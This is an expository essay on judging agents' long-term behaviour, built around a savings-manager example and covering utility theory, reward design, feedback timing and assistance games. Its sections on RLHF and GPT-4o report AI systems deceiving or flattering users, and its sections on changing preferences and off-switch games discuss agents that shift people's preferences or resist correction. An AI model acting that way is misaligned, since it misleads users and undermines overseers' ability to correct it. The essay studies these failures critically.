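# Why long-term behaviour is harder to judge than a single decision, and what agents and their clients should optimise

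## What changes between a single decision and long-term behaviour

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Its standard method fits a one-shot decision, a choice made once whose outcome ends the matter. The chooser lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a value and a probability, and takes the option with the highest average value. But much of the work that people delegate involves acting many times, and each action changes the situation the agent faces next. This is true of a pension manager, a doctor with a chronically ill patient and a program that runs a warehouse. Judging their performance requires answering several questions that the one-shot method leaves out.

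In this field, an agent is a person or machine that chooses actions over time, and its client is the person or organisation it acts for. For example, an agent might be a savings manager, human or software, who looks after $10,000 for one client.

### A single choice

Suppose the client has a $10,000 tuition bill due in a year, and the manager can put the money in one of two funds until then. A bond fund pays 3 per cent for certain. A share fund gains 20 per cent if the market rises and loses 15 per cent if it falls, and the manager puts the chance of a rise at 60 per cent. In decision theory, buying either fund is an act, the market's rise or fall is a state (a fact the manager does not control), and each combination of act and state has an outcome.

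| | Market rises (60%) | Market falls (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy bonds | $10,300 | $10,300 |
| Buy shares | $12,000 | $8,500 |

Shares bring 0.6 × $12,000 + 0.4 × $8,500 = $10,600 on average, $300 more than bonds. But the client has a bill to pay and minds falling short far more than she enjoys a surplus, so the higher average doesn't settle the choice. Utility measures how much a person values an outcome, and one way to find it is to offer her gambles. We can set the utility of the best outcome, $12,000, at 100 and the worst, $8,500, at 0, then ask her what chance of getting $12,000 rather than $8,500 would be as good to her as a certain $10,300. If she answers 80 per cent, $10,300 has a utility of 80.

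The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, writes it (under the name of expected value) in a form equivalent to

EV(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A),

where the sum runs over all outcomes O, U(O) is the utility of an outcome and P(O | A) is its probability given the act A. For the tuition client, shares score 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 and bonds score 80, so the manager should buy bonds. A client who valued every dollar alike would put $10,300 at about 51 on the same scale, and for her the manager should buy shares. The usual defence of this method goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. As Poole (2001), in *Dimensions of Representations for Acting under Uncertainty*, summarises their theorem, a rational agent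 will, under reasonable assumptions, act as though it had probabilities and utilities and maximised expected utility.

Pollock warns that the probabilities in the formula should be the chances that an act will bring about each outcome. In an example he takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, a gene gives people both a desire to smoke and a tendency to cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is then evidence of a coming cancer, but giving it up would not prevent it. A savings manager can mistake evidence for a cause in the same way when using past data. If cautious investors buy bonds when they expect a slump, bondholders may have a poor record for reasons that have nothing to do with bonds.

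Suppose the manager ignores these sums, buys shares for the tuition client, and the market rises. The client ends the year with $12,000, which is $1,700 more than bonds would have given her. The decision was still bad, because when the manager made it, it carried a 40 per cent chance of leaving her $1,500 short of her bill. In this example the worse decision produces the better result six times out of ten, so a client who judged managers by one year's result would praise the wrong choice more often than not. A fair judge asks what the manager knew, or could have found out, at the time. Results are still evidence about the probabilities. If a manager keeps announcing a 60 per cent chance of a rise and the market rises only one year in five, the forecast is bad, though it takes many years to notice.

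### The same manager over several years

A problem is long-term when one decision affects later ones, not merely when decisions are repeated. In lecture slides on the design of agents, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) contrast an inspector on an assembly line, who can judge each part independently, with the driver of a car, whose current decision affects later ones. A manager who received a fresh $10,000 from a new client every January would be much like the inspector. A manager who keeps the same savings for years is more like the driver, because each year's result changes the amount invested the next year. If $10,000 loses 15 per cent, the account holds $8,500, and a gain of 20 per cent the following year brings it only to $10,200.

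Suppose the client now wants to have $11,000 after two years, with the same starting funds and the same odds each year. Whether the manager should buy shares in the second year depends on what happened in the first, even though the market odds are the same. If the manager bought bonds in the first year, the account holds $10,300. Another year in bonds would bring it to $10,609, so buying shares raises the chance of reaching the target from zero to 60 per cent. If the manager bought shares in the first year and the market rose, the account holds $12,000. Bonds would now reach the target for certain, and buying shares lowers the chance from 100 per cent to 60.

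The manager therefore needs a rule that takes the past into account. An agent's history is the sequence of everything it has observed and done so far, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. In the two-year problem, one policy is to buy shares, then switch to bonds after a rise or stay in shares after a fall. A run is one complete course of behaviour, and the horizon is the number of steps over which the judge looks at it, here two years.

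The standard way to score a policy extends the formula for a single act. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey that first appeared in 1999, begin with a value V(h) for each whole course of events h. The expected value of a policy π is then

EV(π) = Σ V(h) × P(h | π),

the average over all the courses that the policy might lead to. They take V to apply to what really happened, while the policy can use only what the agent was able to observe. The two can come apart for a savings manager whose fund owns buildings and learns their market price once a year.

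It is hard to write down a value for every possible course of events, so people usually assign a numerical reward to each step and add up the rewards over the run. Boutilier and colleagues present this as a further, restrictive assumption. In their example, an office robot that fetches mail earns 10 for each moment at which no mail is waiting or in transit, and it collects 20 in one short run of six moments. If every action except standing still carries a penalty of 1, the same actions score 16. If each step of delay also shrinks rewards and penalties by a tenth, they score about 12.2.

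### How much there is to compare

The manager had two options in the one-year choice. The two-year problem has three decision points (at the start, after a rise and after a fall) with two actions at each, so there are eight policies. A third year raises the number to 128.

Over ten years, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories, because each year the manager takes one of two actions and then observes one of two market movements. A deterministic policy always prescribes the same action after the same history. It has to cover 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 choice points, leaving out histories that its own earlier actions rule out, since instructions for those never affect what the manager does. There are therefore 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies, a number with 308 digits. By Poole's general formula, a single decision that can depend on *k* yes-or-no facts has 2ᵏ cases to provide for,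 and 2 to the power 2ᵏ possible policies. The manager's tenth decision alone can depend on nine earlier market movements, so it has 512 cases.

Such a list can be shortened when the best action depends only on the current state and the number of the step. According to Boutilier and colleagues, this holds if the agent can see the state completely, the state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one, and the value of a run comes from step-by-step rewards and costs through a rule that stays the same throughout. If last year's market movement were all that the manager needed to know, the 1,023 choice points would shrink to 19, one at the start and two in each of the nine later years. For the client with the $11,000 target, the right action also depends on her balance. The manager can include the balance in the state, but this makes the list of states longer. Shortening the list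 this way is possible only after someone has decided what to value and how to write it down.

Long-term behaviour can be treated as a single decision in which the agent chooses the best policy on the first day and then follows it. This works as a definition of the best policy, and the formula for EV(π) expresses it. Pollock objects that classical decision theory evaluates actions one at a time. A plan with a high expected value may include actions that would not be the best choices individually, so applying the theory to plans requires a separate argument.

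*Making decisions in large worlds*, by Binmore, discusses the statistician Leonard Savage's view that his own version of the theory is valid only in a "small world", where it is always feasible to plan for every possibility before choosing. A large world presents a more practical difficulty, because some possibilities cannot be planned for until they arise. A ten-year savings plan, for example, can allow for rises and falls in the market, but hardly for a tax that no government has yet proposed.

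### Long tasks, long texts and long memories

The word "long" is ambiguous when the agent is a language model, a program that works by reading and producing text. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on such agents, separates three properties that researchers often confuse. The horizon is the number of successive decisions or actions that the task requires. The context length is the amount of text the model can take in at once. Memory is whether the whole system can still use information from one step or session in a later one.

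Any of these can be large while the others are small. A program that makes a thousand trades for the client can work with a short context if the software around it keeps condensing the record, though this risks losing a detail that later matters. A model that can read ten years of account statements at once may start the next conversation without remembering them. And a program that remembers that the client prefers letters to telephone calls has a lasting memory, even if everything it does for her takes only one step.

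Chen and colleagues also distinguish a run, which they call an episode, from a session, which is a continuous period of interaction with a user. One run can span many sessions if the system saves its work in between. The 50% time horizon, a common measure of AI systems, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes half the time. It describes a system's ability, unlike the horizon of a task, which is the same whoever attempts it.

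### What the single choice left unsettled

In the one-year problem, the judge had the client's utilities, two options, the odds and a single date for counting the money. Over ten years, somebody has to specify the equivalents of these. Boutilier and colleagues include the standard of good behaviour in the problem statement. In their office robot example, one user may want a guarantee that the robot reaches its goal, another the highest average score, and a third a good chance of success with almost no risk of disaster.

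The most basic question is whose aims count. Over ten years, the client may retire or become less willing to take risks, and the manager also has an interest in earning fees. Even if the client's aims are settled, someone must decide how to add up results from different times, including whether a loss in the first year matters as much as a loss just before she needs the money, and whether later results should count for less, which is called discounting.

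A judge must also choose between assessing a policy by its average over many runs and assessing it by the course of one. A policy that enriches most clients and ruins a few can have an excellent average, but this client will live through only one run. Another choice is whether to assess steps or plans. The second-year purchase of shares was right after one history and wrong after another, so it cannot be judged apart from the plan around it. But the manager cannot learn which step to change from a verdict on the whole plan.

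The judge also needs something to compare the behaviour with. In the one-year choice, bonds were the only alternative to shares, but over ten years there are 2 to the power 1,023 policies, and nobody can name the best one in a market that nobody fully understands. A client may settle for comparing the manager with a fund that holds the whole market, and measure regret, which is how much less the manager earned than that fund would have. Finally, someone has to estimate the result. Even if the manager follows one policy throughout, ten years of rises and falls can produce 1,024 different histories, and the client's account statements record only one of them.

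## Deciding whose aims count, and at what time

Someone who invests her own savings knows roughly what she wants from them, and she can judge the result from her account. A savings manager has to find out what the client wants, and the client may judge by things the manager never sees, such as a change in her health or her job. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) calls the first kind of goal subjective and the second objective. An agent with a subjective goal can work out its reward from its own observations, whereas an outside observer supplies the reward for an objective goal. "Objective" here means only that the goal belongs to somebody other than the agent, not that it is impartial or correct.

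Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between gambles over histories. When the goal belongs to a designer, the histories consist of what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes. Two years that look identical in a manager's records can therefore differ in value to the client, because she lost her job in one of them. The theory takes the designer's preferences as given, but a manager can't, because a client may want one thing when she gives an order, another when she hears a proposal and a third when she sees the result.

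### Four possible targets

An agent could follow its client's instruction. It could instead seek her approval, either when it acts or proposes to act, or in hindsight, after she has seen what happened. Or it could aim at her welfare. Philosophers disagree about what welfare is, but for a savings manager a workable definition is expected utility, calculated from the preferences the client would hold after careful thought and the odds the manager could have known.

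The client with the tuition bill tells the manager to buy the bond fund, not knowing that an insured deposit pays 5 per cent. If the manager telephoned her with a list of options, she would be most pleased with a property fund on which her brother once did well. During the year shares rise and property falls. In December she looks at what each fund did and wishes the manager had bought shares.

| Option | Possible values after a year | Value this time | Expected utility | Target that favours it |
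|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond fund | $10,300 for certain | $10,300 | 80 | Instruction |
| Property fund | $11,500 or $8,500, even odds | $8,500 | Below 50 | Approval at the time |
| Share fund | $12,000 (60%) or $8,500 (40%) | $12,000 | 60 | Approval in hindsight |
| Insured deposit | $10,500 for certain | $10,500 | Above 80 | Welfare |

An instruction is easy to check, and following it leaves the client in control, but no instruction covers everything. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to the incompleteness of contracts. A client cannot specify her preferences over every choice an agent might meet, just as nobody can write a contract that provides for every event. They leave open how an agent should fill the gaps and when it should defer to the client. In this example a phone call would probably be enough, since the client chose bonds only because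 she had not heard of the deposit.

Approval at the time is easy to collect, but it depends on what the client believes at that moment, and those beliefs often come from the manager. Approval in hindsight rests on better information but also rewards luck, as her December verdict on shares does. Welfare is what the other three are supposed to track, but an account statement doesn't show it, and a manager who claims to know a client's welfare better than she does can use that claim as an excuse to ignore her.

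### Ratings before and after the outcome

Most conversational AI systems learn partly from approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a system's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate higher more likely. People usually give these ratings straight after the conversation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the ratings come later.

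The main setting is a shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can't tell which of three products have it, so they ask a chatbot that has this information. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable one scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8.

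Liang and colleagues trained small language models on feedback from a larger model that played the customer. In one version, the simulated customer judged the chatbot immediately. In the other, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it judged the chatbot after making a choice and learning something about how that choice turned out. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the outcome score fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

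They then recruited 200 people online and spread them over ten shopping scenarios, with half using each kind of chatbot. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it, which supplied the regret rate. (This is a count of people who were sorry, unlike regret in the sense of earnings lost against an alternative.)

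| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots look equally good in the first row alone. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, first ratings had no significant correlation with how well the customer did.

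Liang and colleagues' explanation is that a rating given before the outcome depends on what the customer expects, so a chatbot can raise it by raising her expectations. A rating given afterwards depends on how the chosen product turned out, which the chatbot's words can't alter. Even when the outcome comes from an inaccurate simulation, the chatbot gains nothing by overselling the product, as long as the simulator never sees the conversation.

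The result is strong for the situation they tested, but hindsight was easy there because a single fact settled whether the purchase was good, and participants learned it within the same session. A savings client may wait ten years for an outcome that depends on both skill and luck. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long processes with many stages would need a more adaptive form of simulation.

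A few months later something similar happened to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

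Before OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update, automated tests generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. It later said this was the wrong call. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

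This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and several things changed at once, so it can't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The account does fit what Liang and colleagues found under controlled conditions. The proposed remedy is also limited, because long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a user who has come to rely on flattery may keep reporting that she is satisfied.

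### When behaviour stands in for approval

Clients often give no rating, so the agent has to guess what they want from what they do. Economists call this revealed preference, and it assumes that people want what they keep choosing. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how the guess can fail even when the guesser means well. It compares the guesser to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the crisps or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away, whereas the host could safely assume that a guest who finished a bowl of salad wanted more.

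In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user of an online platform has two ways of deciding. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. "System 2" thinks ahead, and they count its preferences as the user's real ones. While system 2 is still interested, each item gives it an average value of v. For each item, the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q. But with probability p the item hooks system 1, and the user moves on to the next one without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

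A visit therefore has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, system 1 drags the visit out by another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W and brings nothing. The expected utility of a visit is

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and its expected length is

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

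If the first formula gives a negative number, the user stays away. The platform can observe the length of visits but not their utility. Setting v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8 gives the following.

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Utility to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

As the content grows more moreish, engagement doubles and the user's gain shrinks to nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing the platform varies, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility. If the content becomes any more moreish, she quits "cold turkey", even though engagement had been rising until then. If the platform instead makes its content interesting for longer, with q = 0.9 and p = 0, visits again average ten items, but each is worth 10 to the user. The platform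 can't tell the two cases apart from the length of visits alone.

Moreish content can benefit the user in the model, up to a point. If v rises from 2 towards 2.8 as p goes from 0 towards 1, the user's utility climbs from 5 to 6 at p = 0.5, then falls. Engagement keeps growing until p is about 0.9, where utility reaches zero. A savings app's price alerts could be on either side of such a peak. Some alerts would help the client notice a problem, while hourly ones might keep her looking at the screen without benefit.

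This argument depends on treating the reflective self's aims as the ones that count. Kleinberg and colleagues say they take this perspective, and most people would accept it when the decision is about eating crisps. It is harder to choose which aims count when a client's reflective view itself changes.

### Clients who change, or whom the agent changes

People's preferences change over ten years, and an agent that deals with someone every week may cause some of that change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of decisions over time to include this. The client's cognitive state includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function for scoring what the agent does. The agent's actions can change her state. If one policy is best according to every state she could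 reach, there is no difficulty. Otherwise someone has to choose which state's scores to use, and Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous.

The paper's main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob currently would never want to see them, but if the system shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see them.

One option is to score each step by the client's preferences at that step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems do roughly this when they learn to maximise clicks over time. In Bob's case, the first exposure scores −100, but by the next step his preferences have changed, so each further exposure scores +100. Over any run of more than two steps, the best policy by this standard is to convert him. The objection is that the agent earns its score by making the client easier to please, against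 his initial wishes.

Using the client's initial preferences throughout removes the reward for persuading him to want something else, but it locks in whatever he wanted at the start. If Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. A client can also be wrong about what he will like later. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, and he would then find that he hated it.

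A client forms her final preferences after living through the results, but the agent may have shaped those preferences. For example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might find that soothing her worries about health works better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice would then end up eating badly but feeling no guilt and sincerely satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request. Approval in hindsight has the same weakness whenever the agent can influence the person who gives it.

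A more cautious agent would influence the client only in ways that all the relevant versions of her endorse. Carroll and colleagues propose a similar objective, which rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. But when the versions disagree, an agent that needs them all to agree may have no acceptable option except to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining a good result for a changing client, and conclude that each either permits undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

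The same numbers can describe good influence and bad, so more mathematics would not settle the matter. Suppose a savings client is terrified of shares, and after a year of gentle persuasion she is glad to own some. The manager may have educated her, if her fear was costing her a decent pension, or may have given her a taste for gambling. Her scores before and after could be exactly the same in both cases. To tell which happened, we need to know how the change came about and whether she understood it. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

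### Which of a person's selves the agent serves

Another response is to give every version of the client some say. In the blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), which draws on his book of the same name, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends this for people making their own decisions. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child may not want one much now but may expect to be devoted to it later. Pettigrew proposes that she think of herself as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for them all. Future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them. Past selves may deserve some too, if their sacrifices put her where she is.

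The choice between plans can depend on how much weight the client's present and later selves get. A client of 30 might score a plan to spend her savings on travel at 10 and a plan to keep them for retirement at 4. At 65 she would score the same plans at 2 and 9. With equal weights, keeping the money averages 6.5 and travelling averages 6. If the later self gets less than about 46 per cent of the weight, travelling scores higher. Pettigrew accepts that duties between selves don't fix the exact weights, and that the present self may count for a bit more.

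This is less of a problem for a person reflecting on her own life than for a manager who needs a rule. A weighted average also keeps the incentive that troubled Carroll and colleagues. As long as future selves have any weight, an agent that can shape them can raise its total by making the future client easy to please.

Schrage, in *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, a working paper of 2026, is concerned with selves that take turns within a single day. A finance chief clears seventeen recommendations from her software agents after midnight because she wants to go to bed. There is no doubt that she approved them, but the tired self who did so is not the one who set the quarter's priorities. An agent that obeys whoever is at the keyboard has taken a side between the two without anyone deciding that it should. (Discounting can cause conflicts of this kind too, when it makes a preference reverse as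 a date approaches.)

Schrage's remedy is a charter that the client writes for the agent when she has time to think. Under his sample charter, the agent may not assume that her latest instruction overrides her earlier commitments. Suppose she has told it to flag any supplier's renewal that raises the price by more than 5 per cent, then at 11pm orders it to push one through. The agent records the conflict and shows it to her, rather than silently obeying or refusing. For important decisions, it also asks what has changed in her assumptions, criterion of success, constraints or trade-offs. She can still reverse herself, so the charter does not freeze her initial preferences as Charlie's chatbot would.

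Schrage himself raises the objection that people won't want this. Constant deliberation about which self is in charge could crowd out much of what makes life worth living, and an agent that simply gets things done may be a relief. He answers that the procedure is meant for consequential decisions and that most others don't need it. That seems right for a savings manager, who could apply it to a sudden order to sell everything and skip it for a routine transfer. But Schrage reports no trial of such a charter, so we don't yet know whether people decide better with one.

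### Learning the client's aims along the way

An agent that is unsure what its client wants can also treat that uncertainty as part of the problem, as in an assistance game (also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning). *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that a human and a robot play together and both receive rewards according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not fully know at first. The human's actions are therefore evidence about what the robot should try to achieve.

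Suppose a manager is thinking of moving a new client from bonds to shares. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she cares only about the average result, in which case she would gain 10 points from the move, and a 30 per cent chance that she dreads a shortfall, in which case she would lose 20. If he moves the money without asking, the expected gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If he asks first, and she reliably says yes when the move suits her and no when it doesn't, the expected gain is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Asking is therefore better as long as the delay and bother take away less than 6 points.

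The same reasoning gives an agent a motive to let its client stop it. Researchers call the simplest version the off-switch game. If the human switches the robot off, that is evidence that carrying on would have been bad, so a robot that is unsure of its aims does better by not disabling the switch. A robot with a fixed objective doesn't have this reason to let itself be switched off.

The motive to ask weakens when the client makes mistakes. If the new client gives the right answer with probability r, asking brings an expected 13r − 6 points. This is 5.7 when she is right nine times in ten, but if she is right less than about 54 per cent of the time, asking is worse than moving the money without asking. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) contains a similar result for agents facing opponents: the more rational an uncertain agent thinks the human is, the more strongly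 it prefers to ask.

It also matters whether the agent's beliefs about the client are right. Suppose the manager is wrongly certain that she cares only about the average. He expects 10 points from acting and can't expect more from asking, so he moves the money. If she actually dreads a shortfall, this leaves her 20 points worse off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a similar objection from a researcher named Carey, who showed that an agent starting from false assumptions about the human's values or rationality may still resist correction inside the game. More observation may not correct the error. A client who sells all her shares in a slump might be cautious by nature or a bold investor who panicked. Her behaviour fits both explanations, so choosing between them requires an assumption about how rational she is.

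*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the deeper criticism that the agent in an assistance game, though unsure which utility function its client has, always assumes she has one. If her values are unformed, or can't be put on a single scale, there is no such function to discover. An agent that changes its client's surroundings may also make what it has learned out of date, which brings back the problem of Bob and Alice. According to the paper, assistance games still handle uncertainty better than other approaches. An agent that expects correction will at least leave room for some of the errors its model omits.

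A more practical doubt is whether anyone can solve these games when there are many possible aims. *The Oversight Game* (2025) points to AssistanceZero, a 2025 system that gave effective help in the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. That answers the doubt about the number of aims, but a player with a fixed building in mind is easier to help than a saver who may change her mind. There are also ways to make an agent defer to a human that don't depend on the agent being uncertain about the human's preferences. *The Oversight Game* describes one in which the agent and human in effect bargain over when the human should step in, and the agent doesn't try to learn the human's reward function.

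### Several clients who disagree

Suppose three siblings inherit a fund and hire one manager. The eldest prefers bonds to shares and shares to property. The second prefers shares, then property, then bonds. The youngest prefers property, then bonds, then shares. Two of the three prefer bonds to shares, two prefer shares to property, and two prefer property to bonds. Each sibling's preferences are consistent, but the majority's are circular, so the manager cannot settle the choice by doing what most of them want.

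Adding up utilities avoids the circle but needs a common scale. The tuition client gives bonds 80 and shares 60, while a client who values every dollar alike gives them about 51 and 60. If the two share an account, bonds win by 131 to 120. But a utility function still represents the same preferences when all its values are multiplied by a positive number, as Bowling and colleagues note in stating von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Multiplying the second client's numbers by ten leaves her choices unchanged, yet shares then win by 660 to about 594. The clients' choices between gambles don't show which scaling is fair, so whoever sets the scales decides how much each person counts.

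Pettigrew's selves raise the same difficulty within one life, but a person's present self can at least decide for the rest, while separate clients may have no one to do so. Sometimes the manager can avoid the problem by dividing the fund and investing each share as its owner likes. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI similarly observed that no single default personality could suit every ChatGPT user, and planned to let users choose between several. Such arrangements work only when people can have different things. Siblings who own a house together must either sell it or keep it, and their manager has no common aim to meet until they agree on a vote, a set of weights or a person to decide for them.

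## Checking whether the aims can be written as a sum of rewards

Even when a client's aims are clear, a software agent can't pursue them until someone puts them into a form it can use. The usual form is a reward for each step, added up over the run. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward, depends on this form. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be treated as maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives at each step.

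Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which aims can be written as a sum of rewards. Some sensible aims can't, and an agent that maximises a sum of rewards may then act against its client's wishes, however carefully she chose the rewards.

### Four conditions on preferences

The argument starts from preferences between gambles over histories, such as a coin toss that decides between two ten-year histories. The first four conditions, or axioms, come from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Completeness requires that, for any two gambles, the client either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.

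Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted. Continuity requires that if she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. The tuition client identified such a gamble when she said that an 80 per cent chance of $12,000, with $8,500 otherwise, was as good as a certain $10,300.

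If all four axioms hold, every whole history h has a utility u(h), and the client prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. The reward for a new step can then be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, but calculating that amount may require remembering the whole history. Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step, and the four axioms do not guarantee that such rewards can represent the client's preferences.

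### The fifth condition

Let t be a single step, consisting of one observation and one action, and let t·A be the gamble A with that step put in front of it. Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that each step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all gambles A and B,

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A,

where the fractions are probabilities and ~ means "is exactly as good as". In effect, putting t in front of two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t). When γ(t) is 1, the fractions are all one half. If t is an idle year, A a good decade and B a bad one, the client then doesn't mind whether the idle year delays the good decade or the bad one, as long as each decade is equally likely.

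Their theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when expected utility represents them and the utility of every history obeys

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Here t is the first step and h is the history that follows. The left side is the utility of the two together, r(t) is the reward for the first step, γ(t) is its discount factor, and u(h) is the utility of h alone. An empty history has a utility of 0. If three years bring rewards of 5, 3 and 4 and the discount factor is always 0.9, the utility of the whole history is 5 + 0.9 × (3 + 0.9 × 4) = 10.94.

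We can derive the formula from the axioms by setting A to h and B to the empty history, replacing each gamble by its expected utility, and multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t). This gives u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), so the reward for a step is the utility of that step alone.

### When only the best year counts

Suppose a client cares only about the best single year in a run, as judges rank long jumpers by their longest jump. The utility of a history is then its highest yearly result. Three possible futures have best years worth 3, 4 and 9, and each future follows a year worth 5.

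| Best year in the future, u(h) | Best year in the whole run, u(t·h) | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | r + 3γ = 5 |
| 4 | 5 | r + 4γ = 5 |
| 9 | 9 | r + 9γ = 9 |

The first two rows are both true only if γ is 0 and r is 5, but then the third row gives 5 instead of 9. If this client ranks gambles by their average best year, she satisfies the first four axioms and breaks the fifth. After a 5, she doesn't care whether the future brings a 3 or a 4 but still cares whether it brings a 9, and no single γ can produce both preferences.

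The manager can fix this by remembering one number, the best annual result so far. Each year's reward is the amount by which that year's result exceeds the number, or zero if it doesn't. A 5 followed by a 9 then earns 5 + 4 = 9, and a 5 followed by a 3 earns 5 + 0 = 5.

This adds little to the state. After nine years of choosing between the bond fund and the share fund there are 4⁹ = 262,144 possible histories, but the best year so far can only be −15, 3 or 20 per cent. A client who cares about her final balance needs a larger memory, because nine years can produce 55 different balances. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest sufficient memory when the number of steps is fixed. Two histories can share an entry in this memory if they leave the world in the same state, if the client is indifferent between them whatever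 plan follows, and if they remain equivalent after any further step.

With this method, the client's preferences determine what the manager has to remember, so nobody has to guess in advance that it will be wealth or habits. But if every detail of the past affects what she wants, the manager has to remember the whole history, which grows with each step. Haskell also assumes that the client always agrees with her later self. That excludes someone like Bob, who would come to want the conspiracy theories he now rejects.

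### Exactly one of two

A client may find it easier to sort policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones than to compare gambles over histories. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for some of these sortings, no Markov reward gives every acceptable policy a higher total than every unacceptable one. One of the paper's counterexamples has only two states and two actions.

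In a savings version, the manager reviews two accounts in turn and chooses shares or bonds for each. The client wants exactly one account in shares and doesn't care which. The choice at one review doesn't affect which account comes next. Suppose the rewards are 3 for shares and 1 for bonds in the first account, and 2 for shares and 4 for bonds in the second.

| First account | Second account | Total reward | Acceptable? |
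|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Bonds | 3 + 4 = 7 | Yes |
| Bonds | Shares | 1 + 2 = 3 | Yes |
| Shares | Shares | 3 + 2 = 5 | No |
| Bonds | Bonds | 1 + 4 = 5 | No |

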